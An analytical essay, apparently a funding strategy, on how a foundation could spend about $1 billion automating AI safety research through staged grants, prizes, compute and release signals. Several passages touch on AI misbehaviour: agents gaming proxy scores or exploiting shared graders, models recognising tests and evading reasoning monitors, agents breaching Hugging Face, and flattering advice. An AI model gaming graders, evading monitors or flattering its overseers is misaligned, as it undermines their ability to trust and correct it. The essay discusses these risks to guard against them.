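*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes a staged grant, which pays out in increasingly large steps as the grantee shows results. The grantee first describes a pipeline that might scale, then agrees with the funder on what evidence would justify more money. By default, this evidence is a plot of a proxy for safety against the money spent on the pipeline.

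| Stage | Total | Compute | Salaries and everything else | Result that releases the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million for a year | $3 million | $2 million | A plot that convinces both sides |
| 2 | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | For example, four more points on the plot with little or no flattening |
| 3 | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | Further scaling, possibly to $1 billion |

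The second and third grants could be only a few months apart. After the third, the grantee must publish enough for others to repeat the work. The grantee could also help AI companies adopt the method, join one of them, or turn the project into a business. Hobbhahn wants funders to announce the program publicly, because applicants don't currently imagine they could ask for this much money. The people best able to run these projects could start ordinary companies instead, and he thinks only a serious commitment would attract them.

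Most projects would stop early. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of passing each of the two gates. The funder always pays for the first stage, pays for the second 40% of the time and for the third 16% of the time, so each project it starts costs on average

$5 million + 0.4 × $14 million + 0.16 × $108 million = $27.9 million

Since 16% of projects reach the last stage, the funder spends about $174 million for each one that does. If it gave every applicant the full $127 million at the start, it would spend $794 million per successful project at the same success rate.

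| Chance of passing each gate | Expected cost per project started | Cost per project that reaches the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12.1 million | $303 million |
| 40% | $27.9 million | $174 million |
| 60% | $52.3 million | $145 million |

Three such projects would cost the foundation about $84 million on average, with a 41% chance that at least one reaches the last stage. The foundation could cover that average from its annual budget of $100 million, but a single grant for the last stage would exceed the whole budget. It should agree in advance with a larger funder on who would pay for that stage, so that a grantee promised fast money doesn't have to look for it after passing the second gate.

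The last stage is the riskiest. It raises the grantee's total compute spending from $13 million to $113 million, almost nine times the amount at the last point on the plot. Non-compute funding, including salaries, only doubles at each stage, so it falls from 40% of the first grant to 7% of the third. Even if all $8 million of the third grant's non-compute funding went to reviewers, they could check only about 27,000 of the 200,000 runs. I would release the $100 million in several parts and ask for a new point on the plot each time.

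### Plots that rise when safety does not

If a grantee plots its best score so far against spending, the line can never go down, so the plot can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a pipeline's methods do nothing and their scores differ only by chance. On average, the best of 10 methods will score 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, the best of 100 will score 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will score 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in spending then seems to buy an improvement. The grantee should therefore rescore the winning method on fresh questions before plotting it.

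Hidden tests and audits catch some of the deliberate gaming. If a quarter of the projects that pass both gates have gamed the proxy, each genuine success costs $232 million. If the funder pays an independent team $1 million to re-test each project before the third grant, and the team catches every gamed one, that cost falls to $198 million. Even a re-test that caught only a tenth of the gamed projects would pay for itself.

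One reader of Hobbhahn's proposal raised the harder objection that $100 million was a noticeable part of all the money available for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so a high score on the proxy would have to mean solving a noticeable part of the problem. Finding thousands of worrying features inside a model, for instance, is worth that much only if AI companies could use the same method to detect a dangerous model reliably. The funder and grantee should therefore write down what a developer would do differently if the proxy reached its target, and choose another proxy if they can't think of anything.

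Money is less scarce now that Anthropic has gone public, and a participant in the same discussion thought funders could make these grants without taking anything from existing organizations. But the grants also take grantmakers' time.

### Too few grantmakers

A post on the blog The Counterfactual estimates that AI safety has 30 to 60 grantmakers. According to the post, three investigators at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million in technical safety grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. At that rate, giving away $10 billion a year would take more than 200 investigators.

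Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how the organization has sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. Staff time is still the main limit on what the organization can do.

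Helping to create an organization takes a grantmaker more time than answering an application. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that the grantmaker has to find a founder, persuade them to take the money, and often reshape the project around their strengths. According to its *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving now also pays bounties for successful referrals and uses talent scouts to find founders.

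A staged grant would save some of this time. If each project has a 40% chance of passing each gate, a funder makes about ten grants for every project that reaches the last stage, and the grants average almost $18 million each. But someone at each gate has to be able to tell real progress from a gamed proxy, and few grantmakers have the background to do that. Funders could share a technical panel to examine the projects' plots.

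*From a grants economy to a gifts economy* argues that even a thousand times as many grantmakers could not spend the coming money, because the field lacks the talent and ideas to use it. The paper acknowledges that automated research might one day supply both. If so, the shortage of grantmakers will matter more as the shortage of researchers eases.

### Isolated teams and for-profit firms

Another reader worried that under Hobbhahn's design, each team would work alone to raise its own proxy score, which no one else would understand. The reader preferred open collaboration with academics, companies and independent researchers.

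The risk comes mostly from projects that fail. Hobbhahn requires publication after a project succeeds, but with a 40% chance of passing each gate, 84% of projects never reach the last stage. Their failed methods and broken graders might be the most useful things they produced. The foundation should require each team to publish at every gate, even if its funding stops there, unless the results would help someone build a dangerous system.

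Hobbhahn would let for-profit firms apply too. He thinks they may be better at working on a large scale, while nonprofits may be more likely to stick to their mission. A firm's grant would pay only for the agreed project, and the firm would have to publish the relevant details. Hobbhahn has an interest in letting firms apply, since his own organization would be an obvious applicant.

It seems reasonable to let firms apply for the first two stages, which cost $19 million together. The third is harder to justify, because if a pipeline is about to become a profitable product, investors should be willing to pay to scale it up. The funder could then spend its $108 million on something that customers won't buy. The exception is a method that would be much safer in public hands, such as a test that every AI company should face.

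### Why outside groups should do work that companies could do

AI companies have better models, more chips and direct access to training. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that these companies are best placed to do research that depends on such resources. It also concedes that they have no advantage in many other kinds of useful research, and specifically mentions conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit a company's plans.

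Resolution's founders gave two reasons for not joining an AI company. If they find that alignment is very difficult, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They acknowledge that their own organization could drift toward uniformity too.

Outsiders have this independence but worse access. According to ITPro, the arrangement OpenAI announced in November gives four evaluators some of what its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the evaluators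 can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's fellows get even less access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists a stipend, compute support and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to internal systems.

A company team with better access isn't always the better recipient, because the company might have done the research without the grant. Suppose a dollar buys three units of research inside a company and one unit outside. If the company would have done 80% of its research anyway, the dollar adds only 0.6 units there, compared with one unit at an outside group doing work nobody else would do. If the company would have done only half, the dollar adds 1.5 units, and the company is the better recipient. The foundation should favor outside groups for theory, for tests of companies'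 claims, and for methods they can develop on open-weight models. For research that needs an unreleased model, it should ask for access before offering money.

### When philanthropy replaces companies' own spending

Outside grants can replace company spending too. AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research, since misbehaving models damage their reputation and lead to lawsuits. In a simple economic model, a company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more in capabilities research. If a philanthropist pays for safety research the company would have done anyway, the company can cut its safety budget and may spend the savings on capabilities.

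If companies would have done 70% of a project's research at about the same time, only 30% of it is additional. A full project's worth of additional research would then cost about $580 million, rather than the $174 million for one project that reaches the last stage.

This problem has grown since OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A company facing such a lawsuit has a strong reason to pay for monitoring itself. Hobbhahn ranks monitoring as the most obvious area for his grants, but displacement is probably greatest there. It is probably smallest in alignment theory, which does little for next year's products.

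A related argument is that grants for fixing today's models could reduce the pressure on companies and governments to act. Small, visible accidents make people take the risk seriously, and research that prevents them may leave larger dangers in place. This is a reason to prefer research on more capable future systems, but a poor reason to withhold a working safeguard, since nobody can be sure the next accident will be small.

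A grant doesn't always replace money that a company would have spent anyway. Companies have little incentive to pay for research that helps all their competitors equally, while a charity can publish it for everyone. A grant may also produce a method a year earlier than a company would have, which could be very valuable if progress is fast. Before making a large grant, the foundation could ask the safety teams at two or three developers what they plan to fund over the next year, to avoid duplicating it.

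### Prizes and advance commitments

A prize rewards a result and lets the entrants work out how to achieve it. The funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, which helps when grantmakers are scarce. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million in 1996 for a privately built craft that could carry people to space twice within two weeks. By the time a team won it in 2004, 26 teams had together spent more than $100 million.

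The entrants spent ten times the prize because they also hoped for fame and a business in space travel. An alignment prize may not attract as much extra money, because nobody sells alignment theory. Entrants would also have to buy their own compute, which favors rich companies over small research groups. The funder still needs a precise definition of success, and a large prize gives agents and people a strong reason to game it. Prizes work best where a computer can check the answer, such as the proof of a theorem that alignment researchers need.

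Current alignment prizes are much smaller by comparison. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announces $48,000 for research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. Harms had already given $27,000 in July. The money goes to about two dozen researchers for work they had already finished, at roughly $3,000 each. Harms hopes to make the prizes regular and large enough that researchers aim for them. One of the current awards, worth $14,000, would buy about 640 agent-hours.

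An advance commitment is a promise to buy any result that meets a set standard at a set price. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines, and manufacturers supplied them to poor countries. A funder could similarly promise $12,000 for each new, confirmed failure in a widely used open-weight model. A group that spends $8,000 per accepted result, as in the earlier example, would earn $4,000 on each.

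The danger is that the funder will receive too many bad submissions. If the group sends in every run and one in ten is good, the funder pays for 20 hours of review, or $3,000, per accepted result. A $300 deposit per submission, returned if the result is accepted, would cover the cost of reviewing the bad ones and encourage groups to check their work first. Small groups might need a waiver. The funder should also cap the total and lower the price as failures become easier to find.

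### Shared infrastructure and compute credits

A funder can pay for resources that many groups share instead of giving each group its own grant. *What research commons can learn from UBI* argues that researchers are short of particular resources more than of money: the right chips, data they are allowed to use, and models too expensive to train alone. Yueh-Han and colleagues have taken a first step toward shared resources by publishing their code and benchmarks. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* is another example, offering grants, compute and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

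Shared tools would reduce the duplication in Hobbhahn's design, since each new team would otherwise build its own graders and sealed environments. But the tools need a permanent staff, and an agent that learns to exploit a shared grader can corrupt every project that relies on it. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with similar organizations but isn't sure how that would fit with the security precautions needed for access to the best models.

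The best-known program that combines grants with compute credits is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. They funded 60 projects, with £27 million available, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI. That comes to about £450,000 ($600,000) per project.

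When the program launched, the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. Split evenly among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, enough for about 5,000 agent-hours at $22 an hour. That amount is useful for a pilot, but the largest grant is £1 million, so a funder would have to make about 75 grants of that size to spend $100 million, and would probably need thousands of applications to choose from.

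Other companies offer credits on a similar scale. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits per project for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits like these help show who can use compute well, and a funder could invite the best recipients to apply for the first stage of a larger grant.

The Alignment Project may not continue in the same form. AISI had promised to open a second round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely that year. Several of Resolution's founders came from the AISI team that ran the project. Their departure and the change in plans may be unrelated, but when a new organization hires the people who run a grant program, the program can suffer, which offsets part of the field's gain.

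### Building a new organization for the purpose

Resolution is the clearest attempt to build an organization that can absorb this much money. Its main argument for size is that different areas of alignment research can fill each other's gaps. For example, research on how neural networks learn could show when to intervene in training, and research on scalable oversight could show what to aim for. Separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will have few chances to combine them if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, including a handful of directors who choose their own research and hire their own teams.

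Resolution also expects theory to make automation safer. A proposed method would have to pass both a theoretical check and an experiment. If each check lets through 10% of bad methods and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad methods pass both. The two checks may share mistakes, though. Resolution's founders also stress that their proofs will be about simplified models, so even a formal proof won't establish whether a real system is safe. The founders aren't confident that automation will work in time.

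The grant that pays for this is the closest funders have publicly come to Hobbhahn's design. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. Part of the base is for grants to other groups. The grant process took six weeks.

Coefficient Giving's conditions measure what Resolution uses, unlike Hobbhahn's, which measure what the grantee finds out. An organization can hire 80 people and run out of compute without learning much. Coefficient Giving's choice is understandable for theory, where a score after one year could easily be meaningless. But the foundation should attach a test of what the grantee has learned to any large increase in compute, even if an expert panel has to judge the results.

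A big new organization can also hire researchers away from smaller ones. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be recruiting the same people as other organizations. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it will do little to train replacements for the researchers it hires away. The foundation could offset this by paying other groups to take on junior researchers.

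Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, because the expected wave of philanthropy depends on them. A second funder with ordinary investments, such as the foundation, could be worth more to an organization like Resolution than its grant size suggests.

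### What funders had paid for by late 2026

Coefficient Giving is the dominant source of large grants. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expected its 2026 total to pass $1 billion. Most of the grants above $20 million that its global catastrophic risk teams have ever made date from 2026.

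Other funders have made smaller commitments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the expansion of an existing research nonprofit, including a fellowship for more than 20 people a year. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* concerns a fund that AI companies and philanthropists set up together in 2023. There is now some money for reviewers too, at least in mathematics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports a $15 million effort that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are backing.

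| Recipient or program | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Theory, experiments and automation |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | AI control and related technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 projects, some with compute credits |
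| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Research, policy and training |
| Review of AI-produced mathematics | $15 million | Mathematicians' time and other resources |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million since 2023 | Outside safety research |

The OpenAI Foundation was also finalizing more than $130 million for its AI Resilience program, only part of which concerns model safety. None of these grants sets aside $100 million for AI labor. Only Resolution's grant is large enough to include that much, and it also has to pay for up to 80 staff.

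### Signs that a grantee is wasting compute

Reports that count tokens, agent-hours or methods tried are an early warning sign, because a grantee can increase all three by leaving its agents running. A funder should check how many results reviewers accepted and an outside team could reproduce. If spending has doubled and that number has barely changed, the pipeline may have run out of useful problems.

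An auditing project can estimate how many failures it has yet to find by splitting its agents into two groups that don't communicate. Suppose each group finds 50 failures. If both groups found 45 of the same ones, the total is probably about 50 × 50 ÷ 45, or 56, and the project has already found nearly all of them. If they found only 5 of the same ones, the total is probably around 500, and more compute is likely to help. Agents built on the same model tend to find the same failures, so the two groups should use models from different developers.

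The people on the project should also be getting better at predicting what will work. In Yueh-Han's system, each agent had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, and the system then locked the text so the agent couldn't change its reasons. A grantee could similarly ask its researchers to guess which of two methods will score higher before they see the results. If they are right 60% of the time in both January and July, they haven't learned from the agents' scores.

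A jump in compute use shortly before a grant expires is another bad sign, and the funder may have caused it. A team that expects to lose its unused compute will run low-value experiments to use it up. The grant agreement should let the team return what it doesn't need, or keep it for another year, without hurting its chances of further funding.

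## Deciding when to release the money and how to divide it

Saving, securing access, preparing projects and funding organizations are worth little separately. Savings buy nothing without access to a good model, access goes unused without prepared projects, and projects need capable organizations to run them. Whichever of these runs out first limits how much checked research the foundation gets.

Suppose the foundation wants to spend $400 million in the first year of an intelligence explosion. At $800 per run, that pays for 500,000 runs. Its suppliers have compute for 300,000, its grantees have prepared problems for 100,000, and their 40 reviewers can check 40,000. The foundation gets 40,000 checked runs for $32 million and can't use the other $368 million. It could get twice as many checked runs by doubling the number of reviewers, but not by doubling its savings. If engineers built an automatic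 check that reliably discarded 80% of runs, the 40 reviewers could handle 200,000, and the limit would become the 100,000 runs for which the grantees have prepared problems.

The foundation can sell shares in days and open a cloud account in weeks, but a project takes about six months to prepare, and finding good reviewers may take longer. So it should pay for preparation and people before any signal arrives, and use signals only to decide when to spend its savings on AI labor.

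### What the evidence on research speed measures

AI companies have begun to publish data on how much AI speeds up their own research, and a funder could use the data to help decide when to release money. In late 2026 the data seemed to conflict.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article on the report, the company surveyed 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes without a human in September, up from 7.5% in April. An internal index of 92 tests rose 30% faster after April 1 than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. There may still have been a modest speed-up that the company couldn't distinguish from noise.

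Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His claim and the October report could both be right, because he was judging what had caused the gains, while the report tested whether progress had departed from its earlier trend. But a funder who relied on the interview might release money that one who relied on the report would keep.

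METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a much clearer acceleration at Anthropic. The company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on harder ones. In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence.

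An outside funder would probably have noticed this acceleration late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the models behind it were unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic's own reports were not a good substitute. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR also found that the public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

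OpenAI has published a different measure, the pretraining loss of its models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-4's loss on the company's own code at about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40%. A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

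A funder who released money because of that figure might act too early, because OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. A funder relying on the same measure could also have acted too late. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models learned to reason step by step during that time.

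Data on real work are closer to what a funder needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks agents can do. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

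All these measures concern capabilities research. The think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress toward automating this research, but considers the resulting acceleration less well understood. Alignment research could lag behind because its results are harder to check, so a funder should treat the companies' numbers as a reason to run its own tests.

### Signals, thresholds and people responsible

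For those tests, the foundation could adapt the expenditure horizon, a measure that METR (2026) proposed in July. METR compares how much people and agents must spend to get the same improvement. Agents are usually cheaper for small improvements and people for large ones, and the horizon is the budget at which they cost the same. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

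If the foundation measured horizons on alignment problems, it would learn roughly how much to spend on agents for each problem as well as when to start. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Signal | Threshold | Latest evidence | Person responsible | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon on ten prepared alignment problems | $10,000 on six of them, in two tests three months apart | Nobody has measured it | Head of research grants, with an outside panel | Release $200 million for AI labor |
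| Agents' success on four-to-eight-hour research tasks at a leading developer | 50% | 35% at OpenAI in October | Program officer who follows developers | Repeat the foundation's own test within a month |
| Independent estimate of how much faster capabilities are improving | Twice the earlier rate, with a lower bound of 1.5 | 1.9 at Anthropic, with a lower bound of 1.5 | The same program officer | Repeat the foundation's own test within a month |
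| Delay before grantees can use a developer's best model | More than three months | Anthropic's recent speed-up came from unreleased models | Head of partnerships | Use existing access agreements and shift work to open-weight models |
| Fall in a broad index of AI shares | 50% within six months | Anthropic's shares fell 35% from their peak in about a week, but this was one company | Finance director | Release $100 million in cash for bridge grants |

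Anthropic's 1.9 narrowly misses the third threshold, but the uncertainty is far larger than the gap, so the responsible person should be free to order a test after a near miss. The choice of company matters more than a near miss. At their recent pace, OpenAI's agents would pass 50% on the longer tasks in about March 2027, while DeepMind's agents would not handle half of all code changes alone until 2030. OpenAI estimates whether agents succeed at a task, but DeepMind's figure also depends on how much work its staff choose to hand over.

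The foundation can release the money before it is sure that agents are ready. Suppose that releasing $200 million too early would waste $100 million of it, while releasing it too late would waste $160 million. The foundation should then release the money once the chance that agents are ready exceeds 100 ÷ (100 + 160), or about 38%.

The board may still hesitate when the first signal passes its threshold, so the money could go out after 14 days unless a majority votes to stop it and gives its reasons in writing. The program officer also needs a substitute for any company that stops publishing its numbers.

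### Four scenarios

In the first scenario, agents gradually take over one kind of research task after another during the next decade, as Naam's evidence would suggest. In the second, AI research speeds up sharply and developers sell their best models. In the third, it speeds up just as sharply, but developers keep their best models for themselves. In the fourth, AI shares crash, donors who own them become much poorer, and chips become cheap.

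The third scenario has partly begun. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an internal model that Anthropic had not released. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have held the model back because it was too specialized for general use, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors.

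Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates the probability of each date from leverage, which is how much good an effort does if that date is right. For work to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. By the two contributors' estimates, that future is 29% and 54% more valuable if full automation comes by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely.

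People who can do the research themselves may still have more leverage if the date is 2027, because they can reduce the risk more in that case. Forethought thinks funders have more leverage if the date is closer to 2035, because a field with only a year or two to grow can't use tens of billions of dollars well. But if a funder considers 2027 three times as likely as 2035, the earlier date deserves more of its attention unless the funder would have less than a third as much leverage as it would with the later date. Forethought warns that a slightly different model could reverse its ranking of the dates. It also published the note in January, before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic appeared.

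The need for safety research also changes during an intelligence explosion. Owen Cotton-Barratt uses "safety tax" to mean how much developers must invest in safety to stay safe. He expects it to be low for the first systems about as capable as people, because they have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. He expects it to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, since by then AI may have automated capabilities research much more thoroughly than safety research. Later, AI systems may understand safety well enough to reduce the tax again. He isn't very confident in this account.

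If he is right, the foundation shouldn't spend everything when the first signal passes its threshold. It could release $200 million then, another $300 million if the results hold up on stronger models, and keep the rest for the peak. But waiting too long would be a mistake. Cotton-Barratt points out that people can't put off dealing with the risk from early systems, and that automating safety research faster lowers the tax itself.

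### Dividing the $1 billion

The table compares three ways to divide the foundation's money from 2027 through 2029. The balanced plan keeps the present $50 million a year in grants and adds $150 million in total, mostly for preparation. The $56 million for scaling is the average cost of two staged grants. Access includes $4 million of compute for pilots and up to $10 million for the right to buy about $75 million more compute at a fixed price. Of the $700 million in savings, $200 million is in cash and short-term bonds.

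| Use, in millions of dollars | Balanced plan | Save without preparing | Spend on ordinary grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present kinds of grants | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| Evaluations, projects and reviewers | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute and model access | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling organizations | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 700 | 850 | 500 |

To compare them, let one unit be the good that $1 million of ordinary grants does today. Grantees can use $100 million of AI labor well if the foundation does not prepare, and $500 million under the balanced plan. If developers restrict access, grantees can use only 20% of that amount without access agreements, and 60% with them. Preparation, access and scaling grants count only for the AI labor they make usable. These figures and those in the next table are illustrative.

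| Scenario | Growth of savings over three years | Units per $1 million of AI labor grantees can use well | Units per $1 million of remaining savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual automation | × 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Fast rise, access for sale | × 1.5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Fast rise, access restricted | × 1.5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Market crash | × 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In the second scenario, for example, the balanced plan's savings grow to $1,050 million. The plan produces 150 units from present grants, 2,000 from $500 million of AI labor, and 165 from the remaining $550 million, for a total of 2,315.

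| Division | Gradual | Fast, for sale | Fast, restricted | Crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced plan | 1,172 | 2,315 | 1,575 | 885 | 1,487 |
| Save without preparing | 1,036 | 903 | 607 | 894 | 860 |
| Spend on ordinary grants | 1,050 | 1,095 | 799 | 950 | 974 |
| Balanced plan, if grantees can use only $200 million of AI labor | 962 | 1,205 | 909 | 798 | 969 |

The balanced plan does best in every scenario except the crash, where ordinary grants made beforehand do slightly more good. Saving without preparing does worse in both fast scenarios than in the gradual one, which fits Forethought's view that funders have less leverage when time is short. With preparation, saving does better in both fast scenarios than in the gradual one, so a funder's leverage in a fast scenario depends partly on what it pays for in advance.

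The last row differs only in assuming that preparation allows grantees to use $200 million of AI labor instead of $500 million. The balanced plan then does about as well on average as ordinary grants. The $500 million figure may be optimistic. At $500 of compute per run, it pays for a million runs, and people would need about 200 working years to review them even if an automatic check discarded 80% first. The foundation should find out within the first year whether its grantees are on course to use more than $200 million. If they aren't, it should move money from savings to ordinary grants.

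The averages treat the four scenarios as equally likely and leave out the chance, included in the break-even test, that savings become unusable. If the foundation expects developers to restrict access, it should put more into access agreements, but it should still use the prepayment test before buying compute outright.

### What to buy first

For a funder with $1 billion to spend on AI labor, the easiest first purchase may be more agents for researchers who already know what to ask them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. Giving 100 alignment researchers the same budget for 250 working days would cost $60 million a year. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so outside researchers should probably start with less. The researchers would choose the problems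 and notice many of the agents' mistakes, so this is safer than starting with thousands of unsupervised agents.

The foundation could also buy strategic advice early. In an online discussion, someone asked a writer what he would do with $1 billion of AI labor. The writer, whose first choice would be to pause AI, said it would depend on what the systems were good at, but that people are so bad at high-level strategy that good advice would help a lot. The funder could even ask what questions it should be asking. He added that strategic thinking might speed up more than science, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

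Such advice is cheap, at $2.2 million for 100 agents to spend ten hours on each of 100 questions. It is harder to know whether to trust the advice, which may be skewed toward what the foundation wants to hear or toward the interests of the model's developer. Before following it, the foundation could give the model 50 pairs of past grants without their outcomes and ask which grant in each pair had produced more useful research. All the outcomes would have to be more recent than the model's training data. Guessing would give 35 or more right answers only about 0.3% of the time. A model that scored that well might still give bad advice about an intelligence explosion, which has no precedent.

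The first very large purchase should probably be monitoring research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts transformative new capabilities when pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects that by then alignment audits will work less well and models will recognize tests more often. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Agents can work on that successor now, because monitors are easy to score by planting sabotage and checking whether they catch it. Companies have their own reasons to build monitors, so the foundation should pay first for public methods and independent tests. Agents could also repeat published safety experiments, which would give later projects more reliable results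 to build on.

Some other uses of money may be better than buying AI labor. One list of ways to spend very large sums on AI safety includes rewards for AI systems that report misbehavior, better physical security at data centers, protective masks for everyone in the United States, and salaries of up to $100 million a year to attract top researchers from AI companies. At that salary, the foundation's $1 billion would pay ten people for a year. The masks would cost about $3 billion and are unrelated to alignment research.

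The same list includes a proposal to pay for US residence permits for foreign safety researchers, at $1 million each. Even with agents at $22 an hour, a permit could easily be a better purchase than another $1 million of compute if it keeps a good reviewer in the field for five years. By checking 1,000 runs a year, a reviewer makes $500,000 of compute useful each year. The extra compute would pay for 2,000 runs, but there may be nobody to check them.
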